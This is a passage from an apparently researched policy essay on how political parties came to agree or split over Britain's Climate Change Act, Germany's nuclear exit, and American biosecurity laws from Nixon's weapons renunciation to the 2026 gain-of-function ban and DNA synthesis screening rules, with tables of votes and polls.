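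New evidence about costs does not explain the change well. The Climate Change Committee first estimated that net zero would require investment of 1 to 2 percent of national income. By 2025 it put the net cost at 0.2 percent, or roughly £70 per person a year. Conservatives dispute such estimates, but about 18 months before the repeal pledge their energy secretary, Claire Coutinho, wrote of an "unwavering commitment" to the target. In the months between, the party lost power and Reform overtook it in the polls.

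### The parties in 2026

On June 24, 2026, the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by about 330 votes to 93. The table compares TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) with Carbon Brief's count of the 2008 vote. Carbon Brief's count apparently includes the MPs who counted the votes.

| Party | Climate Change Act, 2008, for and against | Seventh carbon budget, 2026, for and against |
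|---|---|---|
| Labour | 263–0 | 264–0 |
| Liberal Democrats | 52–0 | 50–0 |
| Conservatives | 131–5 | 0–85 |
| Reform UK | Not yet founded | 0–6 |

Parliament passed the first four carbon budgets almost unanimously, according to the Grantham Research Institute's *The Climate Change Act*. The 2026 carbon budget order passed because Labour had a large majority. The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61–60 for a motion regretting the budget, but the motion had no legal effect (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*).

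At least four of the six Reform MPs who voted against the budget had once sat as Conservatives, including the former ministers Robert Jenrick and Suella Braverman. Badenoch has also made it harder for her party to change its mind. In July 2026 she vowed to exclude former MPs and would-be candidates who support net zero policies, as Barber (2026) reports in *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs*. In *Energy is Prosperity* (2026), a speech published by the climate-skeptic website Watts Up With That?, Coutinho said net zero "isn't working for Britain."

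Labour still votes for the carbon budgets but talks less about climate. The campaign group VoteClimate complains in *Budget 2026* (2026) that climate was almost absent from the October budget of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. A week earlier, his government had approved the Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea. The October budget did promote cheap electricity and electrification, which also cut emissions, so Labour may have decided that lower bills are easier to win support for.

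It is less clear that voters led the Conservatives away from the Act. Pew's 2021 survey found no significant gap between left and right in Britain over changing how people live, which suggests that the country was not already divided when the consensus began to fail. But the survey came before the jump in energy bills and Reform's rise, so it is a poor guide to what each party's voters think now.

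### What the Act preserved

The Act remained in force through 14 years of Conservative-led government, and Britain met its first three carbon budgets. No American climate rule has as good a record. But the Conservative prime ministers all supported the Act, at least officially, so no government has yet opposed it.

A government would need a new law to repeal the Climate Change Act. The Lords can delay most bills for about a year but by convention do not block a promise from the winning party's manifesto. Estelle Dehon, a barrister, told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar commitments would breach Britain's obligations under the Paris Agreement and other international law. That could lead to lawsuits but would not prevent Parliament from repealing the Act. A Conservative or Reform majority could therefore do so within a year or two of an election, canceling carbon budgets that run to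 2042.

The Act had more lasting effects abroad. Friends of the Earth and the British Foreign Office promoted it at seminars in Berlin, Warsaw and other European capitals in 2009 and 2010. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries with broad climate laws of this kind, up from four in 2008, and says that New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly followed the British model. Many of the others might have legislated anyway, but these laws would remain in force if Britain repealed the Act.

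The Climate Change Act's design could not give the parties a lasting reason to support it. Cameron took up climate change to win over voters who found the Conservatives harsh. By the time Badenoch led the party, it faced a rival to its right, and attacking the Act had become a way to compete for votes.

### Germany's nuclear exit and its reversals

Germany's Green Party grew partly out of the movement against nuclear power, and in 1998 it entered the national government for the first time, as junior partner to Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats. The coalition negotiated an exit with the reactors' owners and signed the agreement on June 11, 2001. Money.pl's *Niemcy popełniły błąd* (2026) gives that date as the start of the phase-out. The law that followed in 2002 banned new plants and let each existing reactor generate a fixed amount of electricity, based on about 32 years of operation.

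Companies could transfer these allowances between plants, so the law set no exact closing dates. The industry had accepted the deal, but the Christian Democrats and the pro-business Free Democrats had not.

| Year of law | Change | Governing parties | Position of the main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Reactors close after about 32 years of operation | Social Democrats, Greens | Against |
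| 2010 | Reactors run 12 years longer on average | Christian Democrats, Free Democrats | Against |
| 2011 | Eight reactors close at once and nine by the end of 2022 | Christian Democrats, Free Democrats | In favor |
| 2022 | Last three reactors run until April 15, 2023 | Social Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats | Wanted a longer extension |

Angela Merkel's government passed the extension in the fall of 2010. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. She said that such an accident in a technologically advanced country had changed her view of the risk.

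She also had a political reason. In the March 27 election in Baden-Württemberg, a rich southern state, the Christian Democrats lost power to a coalition led by the Greens after governing for almost 58 years. By adopting the exit, Merkel took away her opponents' best-known issue. Her own MPs, who had voted to extend the reactors' lives eight months earlier, now voted by a large majority to close them. The small Left party voted against the exit only because it wanted a faster and more secure one.

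The two reversals left the timetable roughly where it had started, since the 2002 law would have closed the last reactors in the early 2020s. In 2022, Russia cut its gas supplies. The governing parties disagreed over whether to keep the last three reactors running, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz settled the dispute by letting the reactors run for three and a half more months.

### What the exit and the reversals cost

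Germany's reactors produced more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that closing them cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, and most of the estimated cost comes from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. A 2019 version of the paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year and found that this far exceeded even the largest estimates of the savings from avoided accidents and nuclear waste.

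The drop between the two versions shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions, including the value placed on a life and what would have happened without the closures. The estimates also cover years when Germany still burned a lot of coal. As Germany replaces coal, a running reactor would prevent less pollution. A supporter of the exit could also argue that serious accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their expected cost reliably. But the researchers think policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that the exit's benefits exceeded its costs.

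Most of that cost comes from closing the plants, not from changing the plan twice. Several of the reactors that Merkel shut in 2011 would soon have used up their allowances under the 2002 law anyway. The clearest cost of the reversals is compensation. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court largely upheld the 2011 law but ruled that companies deserved payment for some of the electricity they had been promised they could generate, and for money they had invested because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, which is less than the lowest estimate of the exit's social cost for a single year.

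### The argument since 2023

When the last reactors closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right. A coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats under Friedrich Merz took office in 2025. Welborn (2026), a conservative American commentator, writes in *A Government Admitting a Mistake Is the Hardest Thing in the World* that the new government calls the exit a mistake but will not reverse it.

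The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) went further in March 2026 and proposed restarting reactors, according to Taiwan's CNA (*歐洲能源變局*, 2026), while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement insisted that Germany must not return to nuclear power. In June a group of former plant managers and other nuclear specialists told the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible" (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). Their experience makes their engineering assessment worth considering, though they are hardly neutral on the policy.

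Lassen (2026) reports in *Tidligere tysk minister indrømmer* that Robert Habeck, who defended the exit and oversaw the last closures as Green economy minister, now accepts that electricity would be cheaper with nuclear power. Habeck would not say clearly whether closing the plants had been a mistake.

### Parties outside the agreement

In a two-party system, voters who dislike a policy both parties support can do little except vote in a primary election, such as the one that removed the Republican congressman Bob Inglis. In Britain and Germany, they can choose another party. When the large parties agree on a policy, a new party can therefore campaign against it without serious competition, however large the majority for it in parliament.

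How the large parties respond to Reform and the AfD depends partly on the electoral system. Seats in the House of Commons go to whichever candidate gets the most votes, so the Conservatives can lose a seat to Labour if Reform splits the right-wing vote. That gives them a strong reason to copy Reform's popular positions. German parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes and then form coalitions. The Christian Democrats and the AfD together won a majority of seats in 2025, which would be enough to bring back nuclear power. But the Christian Democrats refuse to work with the AfD and govern with the Social Democrats, who passed the first exit law. Support from the AfD may even make it harder for Merz to propose a restart.

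The German exit has also lasted because it is physically hard to reverse. The owners have been dismantling the closed plants and have shown little interest in running them again, so a vote in parliament to reverse the exit would not by itself restart them. Britain's later carbon budgets, by contrast, depend mostly on heat pumps, electric cars and power lines that are not yet in place. A government that repealed the Act could stop much of that work before it began.

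## Biosecurity from 1969 to 2019: laws passed by both parties

Biosecurity means protecting people, livestock and crops from dangerous organisms and toxins. It covers deliberate attacks, such as the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and natural pandemics such as flu. It also covers laboratory accidents, which specialists often treat separately as biosafety. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The same vaccines and hospital beds can help whether an outbreak is deliberate, natural or accidental, so politicians with different worries can vote for the same bill.

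Between 1969 and 2019, the two American parties usually passed biosecurity laws together. Neither party made biosecurity its own cause, and several of the main laws passed almost unopposed. But both parties let preparedness funding shrink between crises, and most rules for genetic engineering never applied to private companies.

### From Nixon's renunciation to the preparedness act

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defense. His defense secretary had asked for a review that April because he expected criticism of the weapons programs, according to the National Security Archive. The military lost little by giving them up, since germs are hard to control in battle and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon (1969) said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and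 Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that he had just met the leaders of the House and Senate, which Democrats controlled.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries, forbidding governments to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Congressional Record shows that Edmund Muskie, a leading contender to run against Nixon in 1972, had welcomed the draft in the Senate. The Senate then took more than two years to vote, mainly because of a dispute over whether an older treaty covered tear gas and herbicides. Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117* records no votes against the convention.

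Congress first controlled access to pathogens after an Ohio man with white supremacist links obtained plague bacteria by mail in 1995. A 1996 law required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving listed pathogens and toxins. The controls were a small part of an anti-terrorism bill that also limited prisoners' appeals, so the 133 House votes against it, recorded in Voteview's *104th Congress > House > Vote 992*, are weak evidence of members' views on the pathogen controls. After the anthrax letters, a 2002 law extended registration to any laboratory that held the listed agents and required background checks on staff. This bill was mostly about spending, and Government Executive's *House passes bioterrorism bill* (2002) put its cost at more than $3 billion, including grants to states and hospitals.

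Project BioShield followed in 2004. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax or smallpox treatment that might never be used, so Congress authorized $5.6 billion over 10 years to buy such products, according to CIDRAP News' *House sends BioShield bill to Bush* (2004). The 2006 Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act added an agency to support companies during development. CIDRAP News' *Congress passes public health preparedness bill* (2006) described this as an attempt to revive a "languishing" BioShield. The month Congress passed the act, the government canceled the project's largest contract, worth $877 million, for a new anthrax vaccine.

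| Measure | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1974 | No vote needed | 90–0 |
| Anti-terrorism law with pathogen controls, 1996 | 293–133 | 91–8 |
| Bioterrorism law, 2002 | 425–1 | 98–0 |
| Project BioShield, 2004 | 414–2 | 99–0 |
| Preparedness act, 2006 | Unanimous consent | Unanimous consent |
| First renewal, 2013 | 370–28 | Unanimous consent |
| Second renewal, 2019 | Voice vote | Voice vote |

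The later entries are weaker evidence of support than the earlier ones. A bill can pass by unanimous consent because everyone wants it or because nobody cares enough to object. The 2019 renewal came more than eight months after the act had expired, as BioCentury's *Emergency preparedness bill heads to president* (2019) notes. (The act lapsed again in 2023, after a House committee had split over its renewal on party lines.)

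### Asilomar and the research guidelines

Rules for genetic engineering came from scientists rather than Congress. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave "sticky" ends, which let them join pieces from different species into recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist called him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

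*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes how a committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide in July 1974 to pause two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or other cells. Berg then chose the guests for a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 150 people attended, some 60 of them from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists also came, on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

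The scientists disagreed about the risks, which they could not measure without doing the experiments they had paused. On the third evening, lawyers warned them about liability for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The organizers worked through the night on a statement that most research should resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that some experiments should stay on hold. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

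The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. Its full guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory for harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective clothing. They also required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding.

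### The fights in Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to allow the research at all, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at the second-strictest containment level. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarreled with Harvard for years, treated this as a public health question in a crowded city. He asked about sewers, and opponents pointed out that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center.

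The Cambridge council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the risks. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some precautions beyond those in the NIH guidelines. The council then passed an ordinance that made the guidelines legally binding in the city and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

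The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least 12 bills on the subject introduced in Congress between 1976 and 1979. The best known came from Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the 11 commissioners would have been non-biologists, Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*.

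Many scientists wanted a federal law too, but mainly to preempt local rules like Cambridge's. A geneticist at Stanford University Medical Center (1977) complained to Kennedy that without preemption every town would reopen the safety debate. Harvard lobbied for preemption in the House, where a committee approved a bill with a preemption clause in March 1978. By then many of the scientists who had first raised the alarm believed new findings had shown the work to be safe, and they campaigned against the strictest proposals. Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous," according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. No bill passed, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979.

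### Self-regulation and party politics

The NIH guidelines helped keep recombinant DNA from becoming a party issue because they gave Congress a working alternative to legislation. The agency could revise them as new evidence came in, and no senator had to take a side in a recorded vote. In 1978 the health secretary had the NIH add members of the public to the committee that oversaw the guidelines, which eased some of the distrust.

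Self-regulation did not prevent public controversy. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers then ran "scare headlines." In the disputes that followed, residents opposed universities and scientists opposed each other. Democrats sponsored both Kennedy's bill and the House bills that Harvard preferred, and two Republicans had cosponsored Kennedy's first, milder proposal in 1975. Luck also mattered, since no recombinant organism caused an epidemic. A serious accident in 1977 would have tested whether Congress still trusted scientists to regulate themselves.

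Critics objected to Asilomar's narrow agenda and guest list. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote in an open letter to the meeting that such decisions "must not be made without public participation." The participants never formally discussed the letter. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic modification and possible abuses of the research, and so dealt with "the means, not the ends."

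Some participants agree that the 1975 Asilomar meeting was limited to safety but defend that choice. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists at the meeting recalls that the consensus at a reunion in 2000 was that it had succeeded only because the organizers kept it to safety. This seems right, because the scientists struggled to agree even on safety in three and a half days. But biological weapons, which the meeting left out, were an urgent subject. The Soviet government was then building a secret weapons program that would use genetic engineering, although a Soviet delegate closed the meeting by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

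### Why the parties agreed

Supporters often presented biosecurity as national defense. Billy Tauzin, the Republican who led the House negotiators in 2002, said they had asked themselves, "What would the most evil mind try to do?" The Senate passed BioShield two days after soldiers in Iraq found a bomb containing sarin, a nerve gas, and a few months after someone had sent the poison ricin to Congress. Fox News' *Senate Passes BioShield Bill* credited these events with spurring the vote. But the FBI later concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory, not a foreign enemy, had sent the anthrax letters.

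Politicians can also cite security as a reason to oppose a rule. In 1997 the Senate approved a treaty on chemical weapons by 74 votes to 26, and all 26 opponents were Republicans. Under the treaty, international inspectors visit factories, and opponents argued that hostile governments would cheat while American companies lost trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, has no provisions for checking compliance, which is partly why it had passed without opposition.

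Most of the biosecurity laws funded programs rather than restricting anyone. Kennedy, who had wanted to license laboratories in 1977, praised BioShield because companies would find "a willing buyer in the federal government," according to CIDRAP News' *Senate passes 'Bioshield' bill*. The pathogen controls of 1996 and 2002 did impose restrictions, but Congress passed both as parts of larger bills and never voted on them separately. Spending also had critics, and all 28 House members who opposed the 2013 renewal were Republicans, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 56*.

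Low public attention explains why both parties supported the quiet renewals of 2013 and 2019, but not why they supported the laws of 2002 and 2004, which Congress passed because voters were frightened. It also doesn't explain the recombinant DNA debate, which was front-page news but did not divide the parties.

The best explanation for the support from both parties is that no organized group stood to lose from these laws. BioShield and the preparedness act gave money to drug companies, hospitals and state governments, and the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2013), praised the House for passing the first renewal. Relatively few laboratories held the pathogens on the government's list, and most of their scientists accepted some control after the anthrax letters. Proposals that threatened an organized group usually failed or passed in a weaker form, as Kennedy's bill did when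 universities fought it. The comparison covers only a few measures, though, and the scientists' new evidence about safety would have weakened the case for Kennedy's bill anyway.

### Preparedness funding between crises

The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from about $300 million in fiscal 2001 to almost $3 billion in 2002. It was hard to keep spending high once the fear passed. Two grant programs pay for the less visible work of preparing for an emergency, such as laboratory staff and hospital drills:

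| Federal grants | Early peak | 2019 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local health departments | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | Down by about half |
| Hospital preparedness | $515 million (2004) | $265 million | Down by about 60 percent |

Presidents and Congresses of both parties made these cuts. The preparedness act could not prevent them because it only authorizes spending, and Congress provides the money in separate bills each year. When the House passed the 2013 renewal, the trade publication GEN warned that nobody knew how closely funding would match the amounts it authorized. The renewal authorized about $375 million a year for hospital preparedness, but Congress provided about $255 million for 2014.

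Funding rose again when a new outbreak began. Late in 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funds for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. But emergency money arrives too late to train staff or stock warehouses for the crisis that prompts it. The federal government distributed about 85 million high-grade masks from the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them by the end of 2019.

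Both parties can support a policy and still neglect it. Politicians who vote for preparedness but fail to fund it face no political consequences until the next outbreak, and a party cannot easily attack its opponents for cuts that it also accepted. Climate spending rose and fell with the party in power, but it at least had a party that campaigned for it.

### Privately funded research

The NIH enforced its guidelines mainly through its grants, so they did not bind companies that took no federal money. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, other federal agencies compelled private laboratories to comply. But Scheffler finds that federal guidelines did not constrain companies. LeRoy Walters, a former member of the NIH's oversight committee, recalls in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that companies submitted their plans voluntarily.

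The gap grew as the industry did. According to Scheffler, commercial work soon made up at least 95 percent of recombinant DNA use. In 1986 the federal government spent slightly more on health research than industry did ($6.8 billion to $6.2 billion), but by 1995 industry was spending more ($18.6 billion to $13.4 billion). The pathogen controls of 1996 and 2002 did cover companies, but only for organisms on the government's list.

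Some cities filled the gap with their own rules. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, it chose Cambridge despite the city's strict rules. For Biogen, strict rules that were unlikely to change were better than none. One executive wrote that "the battle has been fought" there, while nearby towns were still uncertain. Biogen also helped the city rewrite its ordinance to cover manufacturing. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had such rules, and the area had become the densest center of biotechnology in the world, although scientists had warned that local rules would drive research away.

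### The rejected inspection protocol

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make biological weapons. After Russia admitted this in 1992, governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare their main biological facilities and accept visits from inspectors.

In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft and said no revision would make it acceptable. The administration argued that because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, inspectors could easily miss cheating, and that their visits could expose American defense work and trade secrets. Drug companies had also lobbied against intrusive visits. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors. A few staff in Geneva support it, while the organization that enforces the chemical weapons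 treaty employs about 500 people.

The objection about equipment was reasonable, because a small laboratory is much easier to hide than a chemical weapons factory. The rejection was also not clearly a partisan reversal. Bill Clinton had publicly supported a protocol, but his agencies disagreed about how intrusive it should be, and a Democratic successor might also have refused this draft. Other governments could rely on both American parties to oppose biological weapons, but they could not rely on both to accept inspections.

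## Biosecurity since Covid-19: which parts became partisan

In April 2020, during the first Covid lockdowns, 85 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats told Pew that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. By October 2025, the gap between the parties had grown from six points to 25. They also came to disagree about vaccination, the World Health Organization (WHO) and experiments on dangerous pathogens. But in July 2026 the House passed a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and nobody in either party asked for a recorded vote.

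### Party gaps in opinion

| View | Poll | Adults surveyed | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | Pew, April 2020 | 10,139 | 85% | 91% | 6 points |
| | Pew, October 2024 | 9,593 | 66% | 88% | 22 points |
| | Pew, October 2025 | 5,111 | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| Public schools should require measles vaccination | Pew, October 2019 | 3,627 | 79% | 86% | 7 points |
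| | Pew, March 2023 | 10,701 | 57% | 85% | 28 points |
| | Pew, October 2025 | 5,111 | 52% | 86% | 34 points |
| Have had a Covid vaccine | KFF, September 2021 | 1,519 | 58% | 90% | 32 points |
| The Covid virus came from a laboratory | Pew, March 2020 | 8,914 | 37% | 21% | 16 points |
| | Politico and Harvard, June 2021 | 1,009 | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
| | Economist and YouGov, early 2023 | About 1,500 | 85% | 53% | 32 points |

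Republicans accounted for almost all of the change in trust in scientists and in views on school requirements. The share of Republicans with at least some confidence in scientists was still 61 percent at its lowest, in the fall of 2023.

The measles figures suggest that the dispute over Covid-19 vaccination spread to other vaccines. The measles vaccine has been in use for more than 60 years and did not change between 2019 and 2023. But the question was about requiring vaccination, so the answers also reflect a growing dislike of compulsion.

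The three polls on the virus's origin used different questions, so they don't form a trend. Pew let people choose between natural and laboratory origins or say they were unsure, while YouGov asked whether a single statement about a laboratory was true. Still, more than half of Democrats in both later polls thought a laboratory origin was likely. The parties were further apart on who was to blame and what the government should do.

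### Gain-of-function research before Covid

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but rarely passed from person to person. The NIH had funded both projects. A federal advisory board asked journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

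Supporters said such experiments could show which wild viruses to watch and help with vaccines. Opponents thought the knowledge was not worth the risk of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory would cause an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. In reply, Fouchier used much the same accident records and estimated that, with his laboratory's precautions, an accident that spread to others would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

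In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. That October, Barack Obama's administration paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Donald Trump's administration ended the pause in December 2017, and a health department committee began reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. It reviewed only a handful in its first five years, partly because the agency that funded a project decided whether to refer it.

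Neither president's decision divided the parties much. Scientists were the main participants on both sides of the debate, and few voters had heard of the subject.

### How caution changed party

| Date | President | Change in federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Obama | Paused funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS |
| December 2017 | Trump | Ended the pause and introduced case-by-case review |
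| May 2024 | Biden | Extended review to more pathogens and agencies, starting on May 6, 2025 |
| May 2025 | Trump | Halted funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | Trump | Barred funding for seven kinds of experiment |

Donald Trump relaxed the rules on risky pathogen research in his first term, then imposed the strictest ones in his second. The pandemic started between these two policy changes in Wuhan, a city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses.

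Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, raised the possibility early in 2020 that the virus came from a laboratory, and Trump soon took it up. Many journalists and scientists treated it as a conspiracy theory. Twenty-seven scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions that the virus was not natural. Peter Daszak, who helped organize the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan laboratory. When this became widely known, Republicans had a reason to suspect that scientists were protecting themselves.

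In 2021 Rand Paul, a Republican senator, accused Anthony Fauci, the best-known government scientist of the pandemic, of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci denied it. Paul used the phrase for any experiment that gives a virus new abilities, while Fauci used the much narrower definition in the 2017 rules. The NIH later acknowledged that one EcoHealth experiment had produced an altered bat virus that made mice sicker, but said the viruses involved were too different from the Covid virus to have become it.

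After that exchange, a politician's view of the research also signaled what they thought of Fauci. Republicans in Florida banned the riskiest experiments in 2023, and House Republicans tried to cut off federal money for them. Most Democrats in Congress defended Fauci and the NIH. Some scientists who had wanted tighter rules since 2014, including Lipsitch, also called for a proper investigation of whether the virus came from a laboratory, but they no longer led the campaign for tighter rules.

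Despite their arguments, the two parties still supported some of the same actions. A 2022 law, written by senators from both parties, barred the health department from funding research in China and other "countries of concern" on potential pandemic pathogens. In March 2023 the House voted 419–0 to declassify intelligence about Covid's origin, and Joe Biden signed the bill. Biden's health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024, after Democrats as well as Republicans had criticized its president, Peter Daszak, at a hearing. American intelligence agencies remained divided over where the virus came from, and most of those that leaned toward a laboratory had low confidence in their conclusion.

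### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before Biden's policy was due to take effect. It halted funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. They published the new policy more than a year later, in July 2026, and it was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A new government board advises funding agencies on proposals that might fall under the ban, and a working group will consider rules for privately funded research.

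The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the seven banned kinds of experiment include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, and work that revives extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. The policy seems to apply to every pathogen, whereas earlier rules covered particular lists or types. It also bars funding for "mirror life," hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, although scientists disagree about whether a ban is needed yet. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

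Few of the scientists quoted in either report liked the policy. Lipsitch thought it might be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

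The projects already on hold support some of these complaints. The administration paused 40 in 2025, and all of them remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu. Even some supporters of tighter rules found the ban's wording too vague for researchers to tell in advance what it covers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). This weakens one possible defence of the ban, which is that earlier reviewers hardly ever stopped anything, so only a clear prohibition was likely to have an effect.

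A Democratic president could replace the policy as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. Since 2014, no federal policy on this research has survived unchanged through the term of a president from the other party.

### The preparedness act, vaccines and the WHO

The preparedness act of 2006 expired in September 2023. A Senate committee had approved a renewal that July by 17 votes to 3. In the House, Democrats opposed the Republican version mainly because it did little about drug shortages, an objection unrelated to lockdowns or Fauci. In December 2024, leaders of both parties put a renewal into a large spending bill. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill, and Congress passed a shorter one without the renewal. Congress had still not renewed the act at the end of 2025.

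Most of its programs kept running on their annual funding. Some powers ended, including one under which companies that developed treatments against biological threats received a voucher for faster review of another drug.

A decision about vaccines probably mattered more. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Companies can design these vaccines quickly, which is why the first Trump administration had backed them against Covid. The preparedness act had created the agency that ran the projects.

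Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO in July 2020, accusing it of deferring to China. Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office, but Trump restarted it on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. By then the WHO had cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth, largely because it was losing its biggest funder.

The WHO's members had been negotiating a pandemic agreement since 2021. Biden's officials took part, but in May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged him to reject it. Trump withdrew the United States from the talks in January 2025, and the other members adopted the agreement that May. The committee vote was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The agreement commits countries to sharing information about pathogens and sharing some of the resulting vaccines, but it left the details of that exchange to an annex that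 governments had to settle before they could sign.

It is hard to say how much American absence weakened the text, because poorer and richer countries had been deadlocked for years over who would get vaccines, and Biden's negotiators had also resisted some of the stronger demands. The practical loss is clearer, since the agreement does not bind American drug companies through their own government, and the United States no longer has a vote in the organization that will run it.

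### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern to a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies developed their own checks, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

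The Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. From April 2025, researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders of 200 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and the threshold would fall to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In his May 2025 order, Trump told officials to revise or replace this policy too, but he asked for stronger enforcement and a way to cover privately funded work.

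The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main terms:

- Recipients of federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also report flagged orders.
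- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized.
- Violators can lose funding for up to five years.

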